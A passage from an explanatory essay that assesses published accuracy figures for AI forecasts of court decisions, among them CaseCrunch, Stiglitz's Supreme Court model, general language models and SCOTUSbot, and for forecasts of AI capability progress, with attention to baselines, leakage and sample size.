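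The lawyers were also poorly matched to the task. Ralph Cox, a patent litigator who attended the event, objected that they had no real experience of PPI and little time, while the program had all the data. The organisers partly agreed, but they had looked for a subject that any lawyer could pick up quickly and had given the contestants links to the official rules. Specialists who handle PPI complaints every day might have done much better.

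The program's 86.6% would be impressive against any plausible baseline, but it is unclear what it measures. Artificial Lawyer's *AI Beats Human Lawyers in CaseCrunch Prediction Showdown + DATA UPDATES* (2017) reproduces the organisers' description of it as a "validation accuracy", which normally means a score on examples that the developers held back from training but may have used while adjusting the program. The Ombudsman had supplied data on 23,291 complaints, and the program was scored on the same number. So it must have learned either from other data, which the organisers did not describe, or from the same complaints in rotation, as in cross-validation. Either way, the complaints had all been decided already, so the score does not come from a test on future decisions.

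The descriptions of the complaints also came from decided cases, so their wording may have carried the same hints as the Strasbourg judgments. The contest's legal judge, Felix Steffek of Cambridge, considered the descriptions a reasonable basis for predicting the result at an early stage of giving advice. The organisers thought the program won mainly because it made better use of non-legal factors than the lawyers did. An adjudicator's habitual phrasing when about to reject a complaint would also be a non-legal factor, and a program trained on thousands of examples could pick it up, while a lawyer reading about seven would not.

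The founders' claims were more careful than many of the headlines. They said that machines can compete with lawyers at predicting outcomes when the question is defined precisely, not that machines are generally better. That seems a fair reading of the 2017 contest. They also promised a research paper on their approach, which an outsider would need to judge the 86.6% figure.

### Taking out the giveaway phrases

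Steffek later helped to measure the leak directly in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026), a study of 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal, which decides disputes between workers and employers. The task was to predict whether each claim won, lost or ended some other way. A single judgment often settles several claims, such as unfair dismissal and unpaid wages.

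The models received a few words describing the claim and a summary of the facts, which a language model had written from the judgment. The instructions for the summaries were designed to keep the outcome out, but when legal experts read the 1,128 test claims, at least one expert found a hint of the result in 289 of them, about a quarter. Nearly all the models scored better on those claims than on the rest.

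Watson and colleagues then examined their best simple model, which gives a weight to each of 5,000 three-word phrases. They used a language model to pick out the phrases that seemed to give away the result, such as "claimant failed to", and it found 200. They ran the simple model in four ways using this list and compared the scores with those of PhD students specialising in employment law, who worked from the same short summaries.

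| Forecaster | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases removed from the test cases only | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Model trained on the 200 phrases alone | 56.1 |
| Law PhD students | about 51 |

A model that uses only the giveaway phrases beats the specialists and comes within about six points of the full model. The headline comparison, 62 against 51, therefore doesn't by itself show that the model understood employment law better than the students did. But retraining without the phrases lowered the score by less than a point. Watson and colleagues conclude that models use shortcuts when they are available but can still do reasonably well without them, and that researchers can go on using published judgments if they check them for leaks.

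The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second. The list of 200 phrases is rough. When a law professor and a PhD candidate independently judged whether each of 30 phrases was a leak, they agreed on 73%, and the language model agreed with the professor on only 53%, hardly better than a coin flip. The list includes "unauthorised deduction from", part of the ordinary name for a claim about unpaid wages. A worker would use it before any hearing, so it may reveal more about the type of claim than about the result.

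The list surely missed other hints, because a judge's choice of which facts to mention can reveal the outcome without any particular phrase. The retrained model's 61.6 may therefore still include some leakage. The gaps between the top three scores are also small enough to be partly luck, given that the test had 1,128 claims. Testing the same models on the forms that workers and employers file at the start of a case would settle the matter, but researchers can rarely get those forms.

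### Four checks for an accuracy figure

The same four questions apply to any published accuracy figure:

- How often would a simple rule have been right on the same cases? If the researchers don't give a baseline, find the commonest outcome among the test cases and use its share. Be wary if they chose the mix of outcomes themselves, and if the score is an F1, ask for plain accuracy too.
- Do the test cases come after everything the model learned from? Look for a cut-off date. Random splits and ordinary cross-validation don't have one. Even a cut-off offers little protection if the researchers tried many versions on the later cases and reported the best, as with the 277,201 crowds of FantasySCOTUS players.
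- Could a forecaster have had every input on the day of the forecast? Check who wrote the text and when. Check the day as well, since a forecast from the eve of a decision is much less useful than one from before oral argument.
- How many separate cases are in the test? As a rough guide, luck can move a score either way by 100 points divided by the square root of the number of cases. That is about 13 points for a term of 59 cases, four for 584 judgments and two for 3,000. Several claims from one judgment, or several experts on one case, count for less than the same number of separate cases.

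## How well do language models predict court decisions?

Stiglitz's model of the Supreme Court, which uses court filings and oral argument, does better on these checks than most. Its test cases all came after its training cases, its inputs existed by the end of oral argument, and Stiglitz reports how a simple rule did on the same cases. The model predicted 82% of outcomes correctly in October Term 2024, compared with 73% for always predicting reversal. That gap is only five cases, so the result is promising but far from conclusive. General-purpose language models with no special training on the Court have come close to that accuracy in one test, but they predict far more party-line splits than the Court produces.

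### From briefs to votes

A language model learns to predict the next word by training on a vast amount of text. Stiglitz took Llama 3.1 70B, a model with 70 billion adjustable numbers that Meta released in 2024, and trained it further on the justices' votes from OT2010 to OT2023. That is somewhat under 1,000 cases and 9,000 votes, very little data for a language model, and the training took three to four hours on a single chip. Stiglitz started with OT2010, when Justice Kagan joined the Court, because older cases are less useful for predicting how the current justices will vote.

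Stiglitz used other language models to condense the lower court's ruling, the briefs and the argument transcript into a structured summary for the predicting model, because the full briefs contain too much that has no bearing on the result. The summary covers the legal question, the likely consequences of adopting one rule over another, how often each justice questioned each side, and who interrupted whom. Stiglitz left out press commentary, other people's forecasts and the time the Court took to decide, a variable the 2017 random forest had used.

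The model uses this summary to estimate the probability that each justice will vote to reverse. Combining the nine probabilities into one for the case requires an assumption about how correlated the justices' votes are. If each justice is 60% likely to vote to reverse, the probability of a majority for reversal is 73% when they vote independently and 60% when all nine always vote the same way. Stiglitz used a separate set of validation cases to choose a correlation between these extremes, then simulated each OT2024 case 10,000 times and took the share of simulations that ended in reversal as the probability for the case.

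The summaries may have leaked information about the results. Llama 3.1 came out before OT2024 began, so it cannot have been trained on the results. But Stiglitz describes the models that wrote the summaries only as "frontier LLMs" (large language models), and their training data may include reports of the decisions if it extends past mid-2025. Such a model might describe the stakes in a way that favours the winner, as the Strasbourg judges may do when they write up the facts. The effect was probably small. When Stiglitz removed the oral argument and kept the rest of the summary, the prediction model did no better than always predicting reversal, which would be surprising if the summaries revealed the results.

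### A lead of five cases

Stiglitz also reran the 2002 and 2017 models on OT2024, so that all the programs were tested on the same term. The 2002 model's trees assumed a fixed set of justices, so Stiglitz trained it on cases since 2010 and dropped the inputs that relied on colleagues' predicted votes. The last column below converts the percentages into cases. The Court reversed in 41 of Stiglitz's 56 cases, and the crowd's figure is out of the league's 55 cases.

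| Forecaster, OT2024 | Votes right | Cases right | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reverse | 65% | 73% | 41 |
| 2002 model, rerun | 68% | 72% | about 40 |
| 2017 random forest, rerun | 68% | 75% | 42 |
| 2017 random forest, only inputs known at argument | 68% | 73% | 41 |
| Stiglitz's model without oral argument | 70% | 71% | 40 |
| Stiglitz's model | 74% | 82% | 46 |
| FantasySCOTUS crowd | 81% | 76% | 42 |

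The older models predict case outcomes essentially no better than a rule that always predicts reversal. The random forest beat that rule by one case, and the lead disappeared when Stiglitz removed the inputs that a forecaster could not have had on the day of the argument.

The new model got five more cases right than the rule of always predicting reversal. The published precision and recall figures show that it predicted affirmance nine times and was right seven times, so it gained seven cases on the rule and lost two. Coin flips would get at least seven of those nine cases right about 9% of the time. The model's 46 correct forecasts out of 56 are compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 70% to 90%, which includes the rule's 73%.

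If the model predicted another nine affirmances the next term and again got seven right, the chance of a coin flipper matching its record over both terms would fall to about 1.5%. Stiglitz has posted live forecasts for OT2025 on a research website. A score for those would be more convincing than the OT2024 result, even if it were a little lower, because nobody could have adjusted the model after seeing the results. Even small adjustments can affect the score. Stiglitz mentions that fixing one formatting error in the training data raised accuracy by two to four points, or one or two cases in a term.

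The model's lead over the crowd is weaker still. In the 54 cases that Stiglitz breaks down by size of majority, the model was right 44 times and the crowd 42 times. The whole difference comes from one 8–1 decision and one 7–2 decision. These counts may be slightly off, because Stiglitz lists five unanimous affirmances that the model missed, while the breakdown leaves room for only three errors in unanimous cases. Even a tie would count in the model's favor, though, because its predictions were final when oral argument ended, while FantasySCOTUS players could wait for months.

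The crowd's lead on votes, 81% to 74%, is better supported because it amounts to about 35 votes out of 500, although errors in predicting votes tend to cluster within cases. Similarly, in the 2002 contest, the people did slightly better on votes and the program did better on outcomes.

### What the argument added

Without the oral argument, the model got 40 cases right, one fewer than always predicting reversal. It predicted affirmance seven times and was right only three times. Kaufman and colleagues found much the same with decision trees, so two quite different methods suggest that written materials alone help a program little in predicting who wins in the modern Court. They do help with individual votes, where the model without the argument still beat the rule by about five points.

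Chief Justice Roberts had studied the same issue soon after joining the Court. In a sample of 28 cases, the side asked more questions lost 86% of the time. Roberts did not check how many of those results a forecaster could have predicted without the oral argument, so Stiglitz trained two versions of the model and compared them.

The benefit varied a lot by justice. Accuracy rose by ten points or more for Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, and hardly changed for Alito, Thomas, Barrett and Kavanaugh. The model ended up predicting 86% of Sotomayor's and Jackson's votes correctly, but only 67% of Alito's. Kirill Muzyka, who won FantasySCOTUS that term, had found Alito one of the easiest justices to read at oral argument. Perhaps listeners notice things that a summary of the questioning leaves out. With about 55 votes for each justice, though, only the larger gaps between justices mean much.

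The model also missed most of the cases in which the Court unanimously affirmed, including the one over the TikTok ban. Stiglitz's explanation is that when the signals in a case are weak, the model predicts reversal because the Court usually reverses. A good human forecaster would do the same, but it means that much of the model's 82% comes from the base rate of reversals.

### What a Brier score of 0.17 is worth

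Stiglitz also reports that the model's Brier score on votes was 0.17. This is about half the error of the baseline Stiglitz uses, a score of 0.35 for predicting with certainty that every justice will vote to reverse in every case.

But a forecaster shouldn't be certain that every vote will be to reverse. Of the 501 votes that term, 173 were to affirm, and each adds a full point to the certain forecaster's total, which gives the average of 0.35. Someone who knew only that about 65% of votes are to reverse would give each vote a 65% chance of being to reverse. Each vote to reverse would then score (0.65 − 1)² = 0.12 and each vote to affirm 0.65² = 0.42, for an average of 0.23 over the 501 votes. The forecaster doesn't need to know the exact share in advance, since a constant forecast of 60% or 70% also scores 0.23.

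Against this baseline the model's skill is 1 − 0.17/0.23, or about a quarter. On case outcomes its Brier score was 0.16, compared with 0.20 for a constant forecast of 73%, a skill of a little under a fifth. These are solid gains for a hard problem, but about half as large as the comparison with certainty suggests. Stiglitz also calls the score close to that of human superforecasters, people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments, but this means little because they answered different questions and a Brier score depends heavily on how hard the questions are.

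The model's probabilities are fairly well calibrated. Across the votes, the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency was about six percentage points. The model was right in every case where it gave an outcome a probability of at least 75%. There were probably about 14 such cases, given that its forecasts averaged 65% with a standard deviation of 15 points. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would expect to get two or three of them wrong, so the model was either slightly too cautious or lucky. It was right in roughly three-quarters of the remaining cases, a difference that could be useful to a lawyer.

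The Supreme Court is predictable mainly because it tends to take cases in order to reverse them, and a forecaster can use that pattern without knowing anything about how the justices think. Justice Sotomayor has drawn a stronger conclusion from AI forecasts of the Court's rulings. "It shows we're way too predictable," she told law students in April 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Sonia Sotomayor says AI foreseeing Supreme Court rulings ‘shows we’re way too predictable’*. She worried that the justices were not opening their minds enough to new ideas.

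### Too many party-line votes

Most lawyers who want a forecast will ask a general-purpose model rather than train their own. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested four of these models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4) on every case argued in October Term 2025. All four came out before the term opened, so their training cannot have included its decisions.

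Some of the forecasts were surprisingly accurate, but Stillwell and Harrington concluded that the usual measures overstated the models' ability. Much of the accuracy in predicting individual justices' votes came from knowing how the Court usually divides between conservatives and liberals, and owed little to analysis of the particular case. The models also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court decided on narrow, technical grounds.

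Counting votes gives a lot of credit for this kind of knowledge. When the six conservatives and three liberals divide along the usual lines, a forecaster who correctly guesses which bloc will favour reversal gets nine votes right from a single guess. A fair test of a model's insight into the justices would therefore compare it with a rule that always predicts the usual blocs. The closest match in Stiglitz's comparison is the rerun of the 2002 model, which relies on the political direction of the lower court's ruling and got 68% of votes right. Stiglitz's own model beat that rerun by six percentage points and beat always predicting reversal by nine.

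Legal commentator Sarah Isgur found the same bias in an informal test on the previous term, in which she gave a popular AI model the briefs in each OT2024 case. The model predicted that 21% of decisions would be unanimous and 42% would be 6–3, but the actual shares were 42% and 15%, according to the Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court*. Stiglitz's breakdown of 54 cases closely matches the actual shares, with 23 unanimous decisions and nine 6–3 decisions.

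Isgur took this as evidence that language models are "notoriously bad" at predicting outcomes, but the figures describe only the size of the majority. A forecaster can get that wrong and still name the winner. For example, a model that predicts a 6–3 reversal gets the outcome and six of the nine votes right if the Court reverses 9–0, but gets the outcome and six votes wrong if the Court affirms 9–0.

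Political preconceptions also caused errors in Stiglitz's specially trained model. In *Thompson v. United States*, the question was whether a law against "false" statements to a bank regulator also covers statements that are merely misleading. The model predicted that Alito and Thomas would vote to uphold the conviction, probably because they seldom side with criminal defendants. Both voted to reverse, and Stiglitz suspects that their commitment to the literal text of statutes outweighed their usual sympathies. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, which concerned a Texas law requiring pornography websites to check visitors' ages, the model predicted that they would vote against the state, in keeping with their record of striking down regulation on free-speech grounds. Both voted to uphold the law, and Thomas wrote the opinion.

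Despite this bias, general models can predict outcomes well. In *LLMs as Court SuperForecasters?* (2026), Amit Haim and colleagues prompted several of them, without special training, to predict the cases of OT2023. Stiglitz reports that the models' accuracy ranged from 76% to 82%, or about 45 to 48 of the term's 59 cases. The FantasySCOTUS crowd got 49 right, and always predicting reversal would get about 42 right if the Court reversed at its long-run rate. The best general model did about as well as Stiglitz's model, though in a different term.

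The main worry about this result is again leakage. The Court had decided every OT2023 case by July 2024, so the training data of a later model could have included reports of the decisions. A model that had memorized them would score close to 100%, so memorization cannot explain everything, but vague traces of the news coverage could easily account for the gap of three to six cases between these models and the rule. Stillwell and Harrington avoid this problem by using a term that began after the models' release, as long as the models could not search the web.

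Newer models may do better. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and developers have already replaced all four models that Stillwell and Harrington tested. But predictions of case outcomes have limited room to improve. In a term like OT2024, a perfect forecaster would get 15 more cases right than the always-reverse rule, and Stiglitz's model has already gained five of those 15.

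### Three legal products and one bank robbery

One case can illustrate these forecasts. In May 2019 a man robbed a bank near Richmond, Virginia. The police obtained a warrant for Google's records of every phone within 150 metres of the bank during the hour around the robbery. Google first supplied anonymous data. The police then used the same warrant, without going back to a judge, to request more data on some of the phones and finally the names behind three accounts. One belonged to Okello Chatrie, who pleaded guilty but argued that the police had violated the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches. Fifteen of the sixteen lower-court judges who considered the matter refused to throw out the evidence.

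The Supreme Court argument in April 2026 seemed to go badly for Chatrie, judging by the AP's *Supreme Court seems inclined to allow police to use geofence warrants* (2026). The law professor Orin Kerr, writing the same day, called it "a good morning for the government" in *A Few Thoughts on the Chatrie Oral Argument* (2026).

Seven weeks later, the National Law Review's *Can Legal AI Platforms Predict U.S. Supreme Court Decisions?* (2026) published forecasts from the legal AI products CoCounsel, Harvey and Lexis+ Protégé. The testers gave each product the same briefs, court record and argument transcript, and the same instructions to act as the justices, predict every vote and draft the opinions. They published the forecasts before the Court ruled so that news of the decision could not leak into them, and did not disclose which product had made which forecast.

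All three products predicted that Chatrie would win, two by 5–4 and the third by 7–2. The Court ruled 6–3 in Chatrie's favour. Justice Kagan wrote the majority opinion, joined by Roberts, Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson, according to Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Geofence Ruling Expands Constitutional Privacy Protection for Electronic Records*. The two products that predicted 5–4 wrongly put Kavanaugh in dissent. The third placed him correctly but gave Chatrie one vote too many.

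The three correct forecasts are no evidence of skill beyond the base rate, because a rule of always predicting reversal would also have picked Chatrie. The forecasts are also not independent, since the products worked from identical documents and may rely on similar underlying models. Those documents included two filings by Chatrie's lawyers, the petition and the opening brief, but only one by the government, which may have tilted the forecasts towards Chatrie. The testers ran each product once and warned that one case cannot establish reliability.

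The observers were also less wrong than the result suggests, because they were addressing a slightly different question from whether the Court would reverse. AP's report concerned whether police could go on using these warrants, and Kerr expected the justices to reject the broad argument that such warrants are always unconstitutional. The Court did reverse, but it held only that obtaining Chatrie's records was a search, and sent the case back to the court of appeals to decide whether the warrant was good enough. The ruling did not declare the practice unconstitutional, as the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court finds geofence warrants constitute a search under Fourth Amendment* noted, so police may keep using these warrants for now.

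The products were worse at predicting the reasons for the decision. Taken together, their forecasts suggested that the Court would require closer judicial oversight of the later steps, when police narrow the list and ask for names, but the Court left that question open. A police department that had planned around the predicted reasoning would have prepared for new rules that did not arrive, even though the products predicted the winner correctly.

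### The Economist's SCOTUSbot

The best-known public forecaster of this kind is SCOTUSbot, which *The Economist* began using in summer 2025. It predicts cases using a digital twin of each justice, built from their votes, speeches and writings. The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* (2026) describes two earlier versions as "reasonably accurate" on important rulings but gives no score.

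In that article, published in May 2026, the bot predicted that President Trump would lose *Trump v. Barbara*, the birthright citizenship case, by 8–1. He did lose, though probably by a closer margin, since a commentator in Harvard Law School's *Evaluating Supreme Court's 2025-26 term* accepted the outcome but was dismayed by the vote. The correct outcome adds little to the bot's record, because the administration was already a heavy underdog. Feldman recalls that a Washington Post analysis before the argument rated its chances as extremely low.

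For a case about whether the president could remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the bot predicted a defeat by "7-2 or 6-3". Giving a range conveys uncertainty, but the prediction is hard to score without a probability for each result.

For OT2025, the public forecasting site Good Judgment Open invited people to compete with the bot on several headline cases (Good Judgment Open, *The Economist*). Scoring both sides' probabilities on the same questions after the last decision would be a better test, showing whether the bot adds anything to what informed members of the public already expect. It still wouldn't show much about how well the bot predicts the Court's ordinary cases. Big, controversial cases tend to be decided in June, and Stiglitz's model predicted 90% of the June decisions in OT2024 correctly, so headline cases may be easier to predict than the rest.

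## How accurate have forecasts of AI capabilities been?

Most of the forecasts of AI capabilities that researchers have checked were too low. In 2022, experts and superforecasters assigned low probabilities to test scores that AI systems reached within three years. In 2025, a panel of experts forecast a figure for 2030 that AI systems passed in 2026. Forecasts of benchmark scores for the end of 2025 were much closer. But the record is shorter than that of court forecasting, and it is harder to identify the simple rule that a forecaster should beat.

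### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, the organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put 172 questions to 169 people, who were either superforecasters or experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. By September 2025 the organisers could score 38 of the questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* summarises the results.

Four of the results were about how AI systems performed on hard tests. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in dozens of subjects, and QuALITY tests reading comprehension on long passages. The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, and AI systems reached its gold-medal standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

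| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower progress on all four tests, and they expected the olympiad gold years later than it came. An 80% range leaves a 10% chance on either side, so if the percentages are the chances each group gave to progress at least this fast, three of the four results fell outside the superforecasters' 80% range and one fell outside the experts'. About one result in five should fall outside an 80% range, so the experts' ranges were probably wide enough, but they were centred too low on all four tests.

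The experts did not beat the superforecasters overall. Across the 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be luck. The experts' lead on AI may also owe more to optimism than to insight, because experts on climate technology were also optimistic and turned out to be wrong. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million.

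Like the legal experts of 2002, the typical forecaster lost to simple rules. One rule predicted that nothing would change, and the other extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events, which did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts did better than individual forecasters. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but none that it beat the trend rule.

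### Forecasts for the end of 2025

A no-change rule should do much worse on questions that are only about AI. We can check this with a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) reports that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, and that all the questions concerned the end of 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the results in early 2026.

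The respondents were not typical of AI researchers. Most had heard of the survey through social media or AI Digest's newsletter. Nearly three quarters said they had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half of the respondents expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

They forecast the best score on five benchmarks:

- RE-Bench, seven open-ended machine-learning problems, scored so that 1 matches a human expert
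- SWE-bench Verified, 500 small software problems from real projects
- Cybench, 40 tasks from hacking competitions
- OSWorld, 361 simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document
- FrontierMath, several hundred extremely hard mathematics problems

They also forecast the combined annualised revenue (a month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem.

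| Question | At start | Median forecast | Result | Error of no change | Error of trend-followers | Error of median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.53 | 0.23 or less | 0.03 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 26 | about 9 | 7 |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 47 | under 20 | 20 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 48 | n/a | 13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 39 | about 34 | 1 |
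| Revenue | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | $26bn | $16bn to $21bn | $14bn |
| Public concern | 0.45% | 2% | 0.6% | 0.2 | n/a | 1.4 |

The trend column is rough because it relies on forecasts that Epoch AI traces to some kind of extrapolation. On RE-Bench, people who followed past rates of improvement tended to forecast between 0.9 and 1.2. On SWE-bench Verified, some forecast about 90%, arguing that scores rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve. On Cybench, many respondents ignored the trend, and extending it would have raised their forecasts. Any figure between 62% and 100% would have been closer to the result than the median forecast. The FrontierMath entry comes from an Epoch AI researcher who thought in May 2025 that 75% was a reasonable forecast, partly because of simulations of benchmark progress. For revenue, many respondents doubled or tripled the starting figure. On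 OSWorld, respondents disagreed mostly about how hard the tasks were.

On the four benchmarks with percentage scores, the median forecast missed by 10 points on average and the no-change rule by 40. Part of the rule's error came from outdated starting scores. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 72% on SWE-bench Verified and 24% on FrontierMath. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* acknowledges that OpenAI's earlier model o1 had already scored 45% on Cybench, although the survey listed the record as 35%. With these newer scores as the starting point, the no-change rule misses by 28 points on average, and by only nine on SWE-bench Verified.

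The outdated starting score probably explains part of the error in the Cybench forecast too. Respondents added 27 points to the 35% they were given, and adding the same gain to 45% would have halved the error. Epoch AI suggests another cause, that many respondents expected companies to keep quiet about high scores on a hacking test because they would attract scrutiny.

The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. The median of forecasts made before o3 was about 30% below the final result, and the median of those made after it was about 10% above. The pooled median fell between them, almost exactly at the final result.

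Many respondents also gave 80% ranges. On the five benchmarks, these contained the result about 81% of the time, which is excellent calibration, though based on only five results. Their revenue ranges did so only 58% of the time. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold from a corrected starting figure of $6.4 billion, so even forecasts that it would triple were far too low.

Three other questions, with yes-or-no answers, asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risk from its models. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' Brier score is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for forecasting 50% each time, although always predicting no change would have been wrong on all three.

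### Looking for an AI version of "always reverse"

The no-change rule gave the best forecasts of public concern but did very badly on every benchmark, so it can't serve as a baseline for AI forecasts the way the always-reverse rule does for Supreme Court predictions. A better baseline is to assume that the recent trend will continue. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) supports this by noting that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable, but long-run progress in fields such as computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been remarkably regular, and early trends in AI performance looked regular too. It also cites a long study of political forecasts in which experts did worse than crude extrapolation.

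A trend line depends on choices that the always-reverse rule doesn't require. In the month after FrontierMath's release, the best score rose from 2% to 24%. A straight line through those two points reaches 100% by about April 2025, but the actual score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%. Treating o3's score as a one-off would have produced an almost flat line, which would also have been wrong.

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd describes two mistakes in his own forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 it was unclear whether this would last. Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress continued on the new one. He also overlooked that, on a steady exponential curve, a rise from 2% to 4% takes as long as one from 10% to 20%.

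An even simpler rule is to assume that in a year AI closes half the gap between the current best score and 100%. From the survey's starting scores, this rule would have given 77.5% on SWE-bench Verified, 67.5% on Cybench, 62% on OSWorld and 51% on FrontierMath. Its average error would have been just under 10 points, about the same as that of the median forecast from the 421 respondents.

That comparison makes the halving rule look more accurate than it is, because the rule's single number was chosen to fit the results it is scored on, much as the best of the 277,201 FantasySCOTUS crowds was. Applied to FrontierMath at the end of 2025, the rule gives 70% for the end of 2026, but the score had already reached 94% by September. Todd's own forecast of 32%, which was higher than most, was much further off.

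Court forecasters can check a rule like this against about 55 yes-or-no rulings a year, made by mostly the same people under similar procedures. In the AI Digest survey, ten questions were settled in its year. It takes roughly 290 cases to tell a good court forecaster from a strong baseline. Collecting that many takes about five court terms, but would take 29 years at ten questions a year. Questions that ask for a number provide more information than yes-or-no questions, which would shorten the wait. But the results are also correlated, which would lengthen it, because a single new model can set the record on several benchmarks on the same day.

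Conditions also change faster in AI than at the Court. The reversal rate varies from term to term, but the long-run average would never have been far off. In AI, the pace of progress changed in 2024. The tests also change. Epoch AI notes that a July 2025 update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, so the scores of 24.5% at the start of the survey and 72.6% at the end are not quite comparable.

The choice of benchmarks matters most. Just as the justices tend to take cases whose lower-court rulings they want to change, people who write questions about AI pick benchmarks with plenty of room for improvement, since a forecast is of little use for a test that AI has nearly mastered. Scores on all four benchmarks in the 2025 survey that are scored as percentages rose by at least 25 points in a year.

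The Court's selection of cases is fairly stable, but benchmark writers aim for something harder each time, so gains on one benchmark may be a poor guide to gains on the next. FrontierMath is now nearly used up as a source of forecasting questions. The AI Futures Project published a detailed scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that most of the benchmarks the group now considers most important did not exist when it wrote the scenario, so it could not register forecasts for them.

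### Forecasts for 2026

AI systems exceeded several forecasts for the end of 2026 long before the year ended. Many of these forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public.

In November and December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Within weeks of the survey closing, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, matching the 2030 forecast, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. But the hard set had only 15 problems, as a reader of that report pointed out, so the experts expected about two correct answers in 2026 and the model gave five.

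The forecasting error on FrontierMath is harder to attribute to a small sample. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert forecast a score of 75% by 2030. Todd reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

Another measure is the time horizon used by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of the software tasks that an AI system can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. In spring 2026 the record at 80% success was 1.5 hours. LEAP's experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.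 That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

Forecasters underestimated revenue again. Todd reports that superforecasters expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, and that it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually fast progress, put the largest AI company's annual revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion.

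Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, made a more varied set of predictions in January 2026. Cotra named five tasks that AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In mid-August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reported the score so far:

- AI had clearly managed two of the easier tasks. Models had finished a Pokémon game, and several systems had a perfect score at the 2026 olympiad, including the hardest problem.
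- Planning a child's birthday party, making a coherent four-minute video and creating a simple story game were still in doubt.
- Of the harder tasks, only one had fallen, and only "in spirit". AI systems had proved results good enough for a top mathematics journal, but it was unclear whether they could write the paper unaided.
- Organising a wedding for 100 guests was nowhere near.

Cotra judged that AI was reaching milestones 30% to 50% faster than expected. If the forecast probabilities were right, AI should complete about four of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones by the end of December. By mid-August it had completed two of the easier tasks and one of the harder ones, which is not far from that pace, so the count alone is weak evidence that the forecasts were too low. The errors were mostly in mathematics, where AI progressed much faster than forecast, while progress in logistics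 and video was roughly as forecast.

Mathematics also produced the biggest surprise of the year. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered prizes for seven famous problems, and mathematicians had since solved one. Todd reports that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved another, although formal validation could take several years. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for such a breakthrough was about 2054. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

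In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts a broader version of the question, which counted substantial help from AI as well as a full solution. The median expert gave a 60% chance by 2040. If the September result holds up, the event happened well before 2040, so the forecast was not wrong. But 60% spread evenly over 15 years is only four percentage points a year, which suggests the experts thought it was unlikely to happen in the first year.

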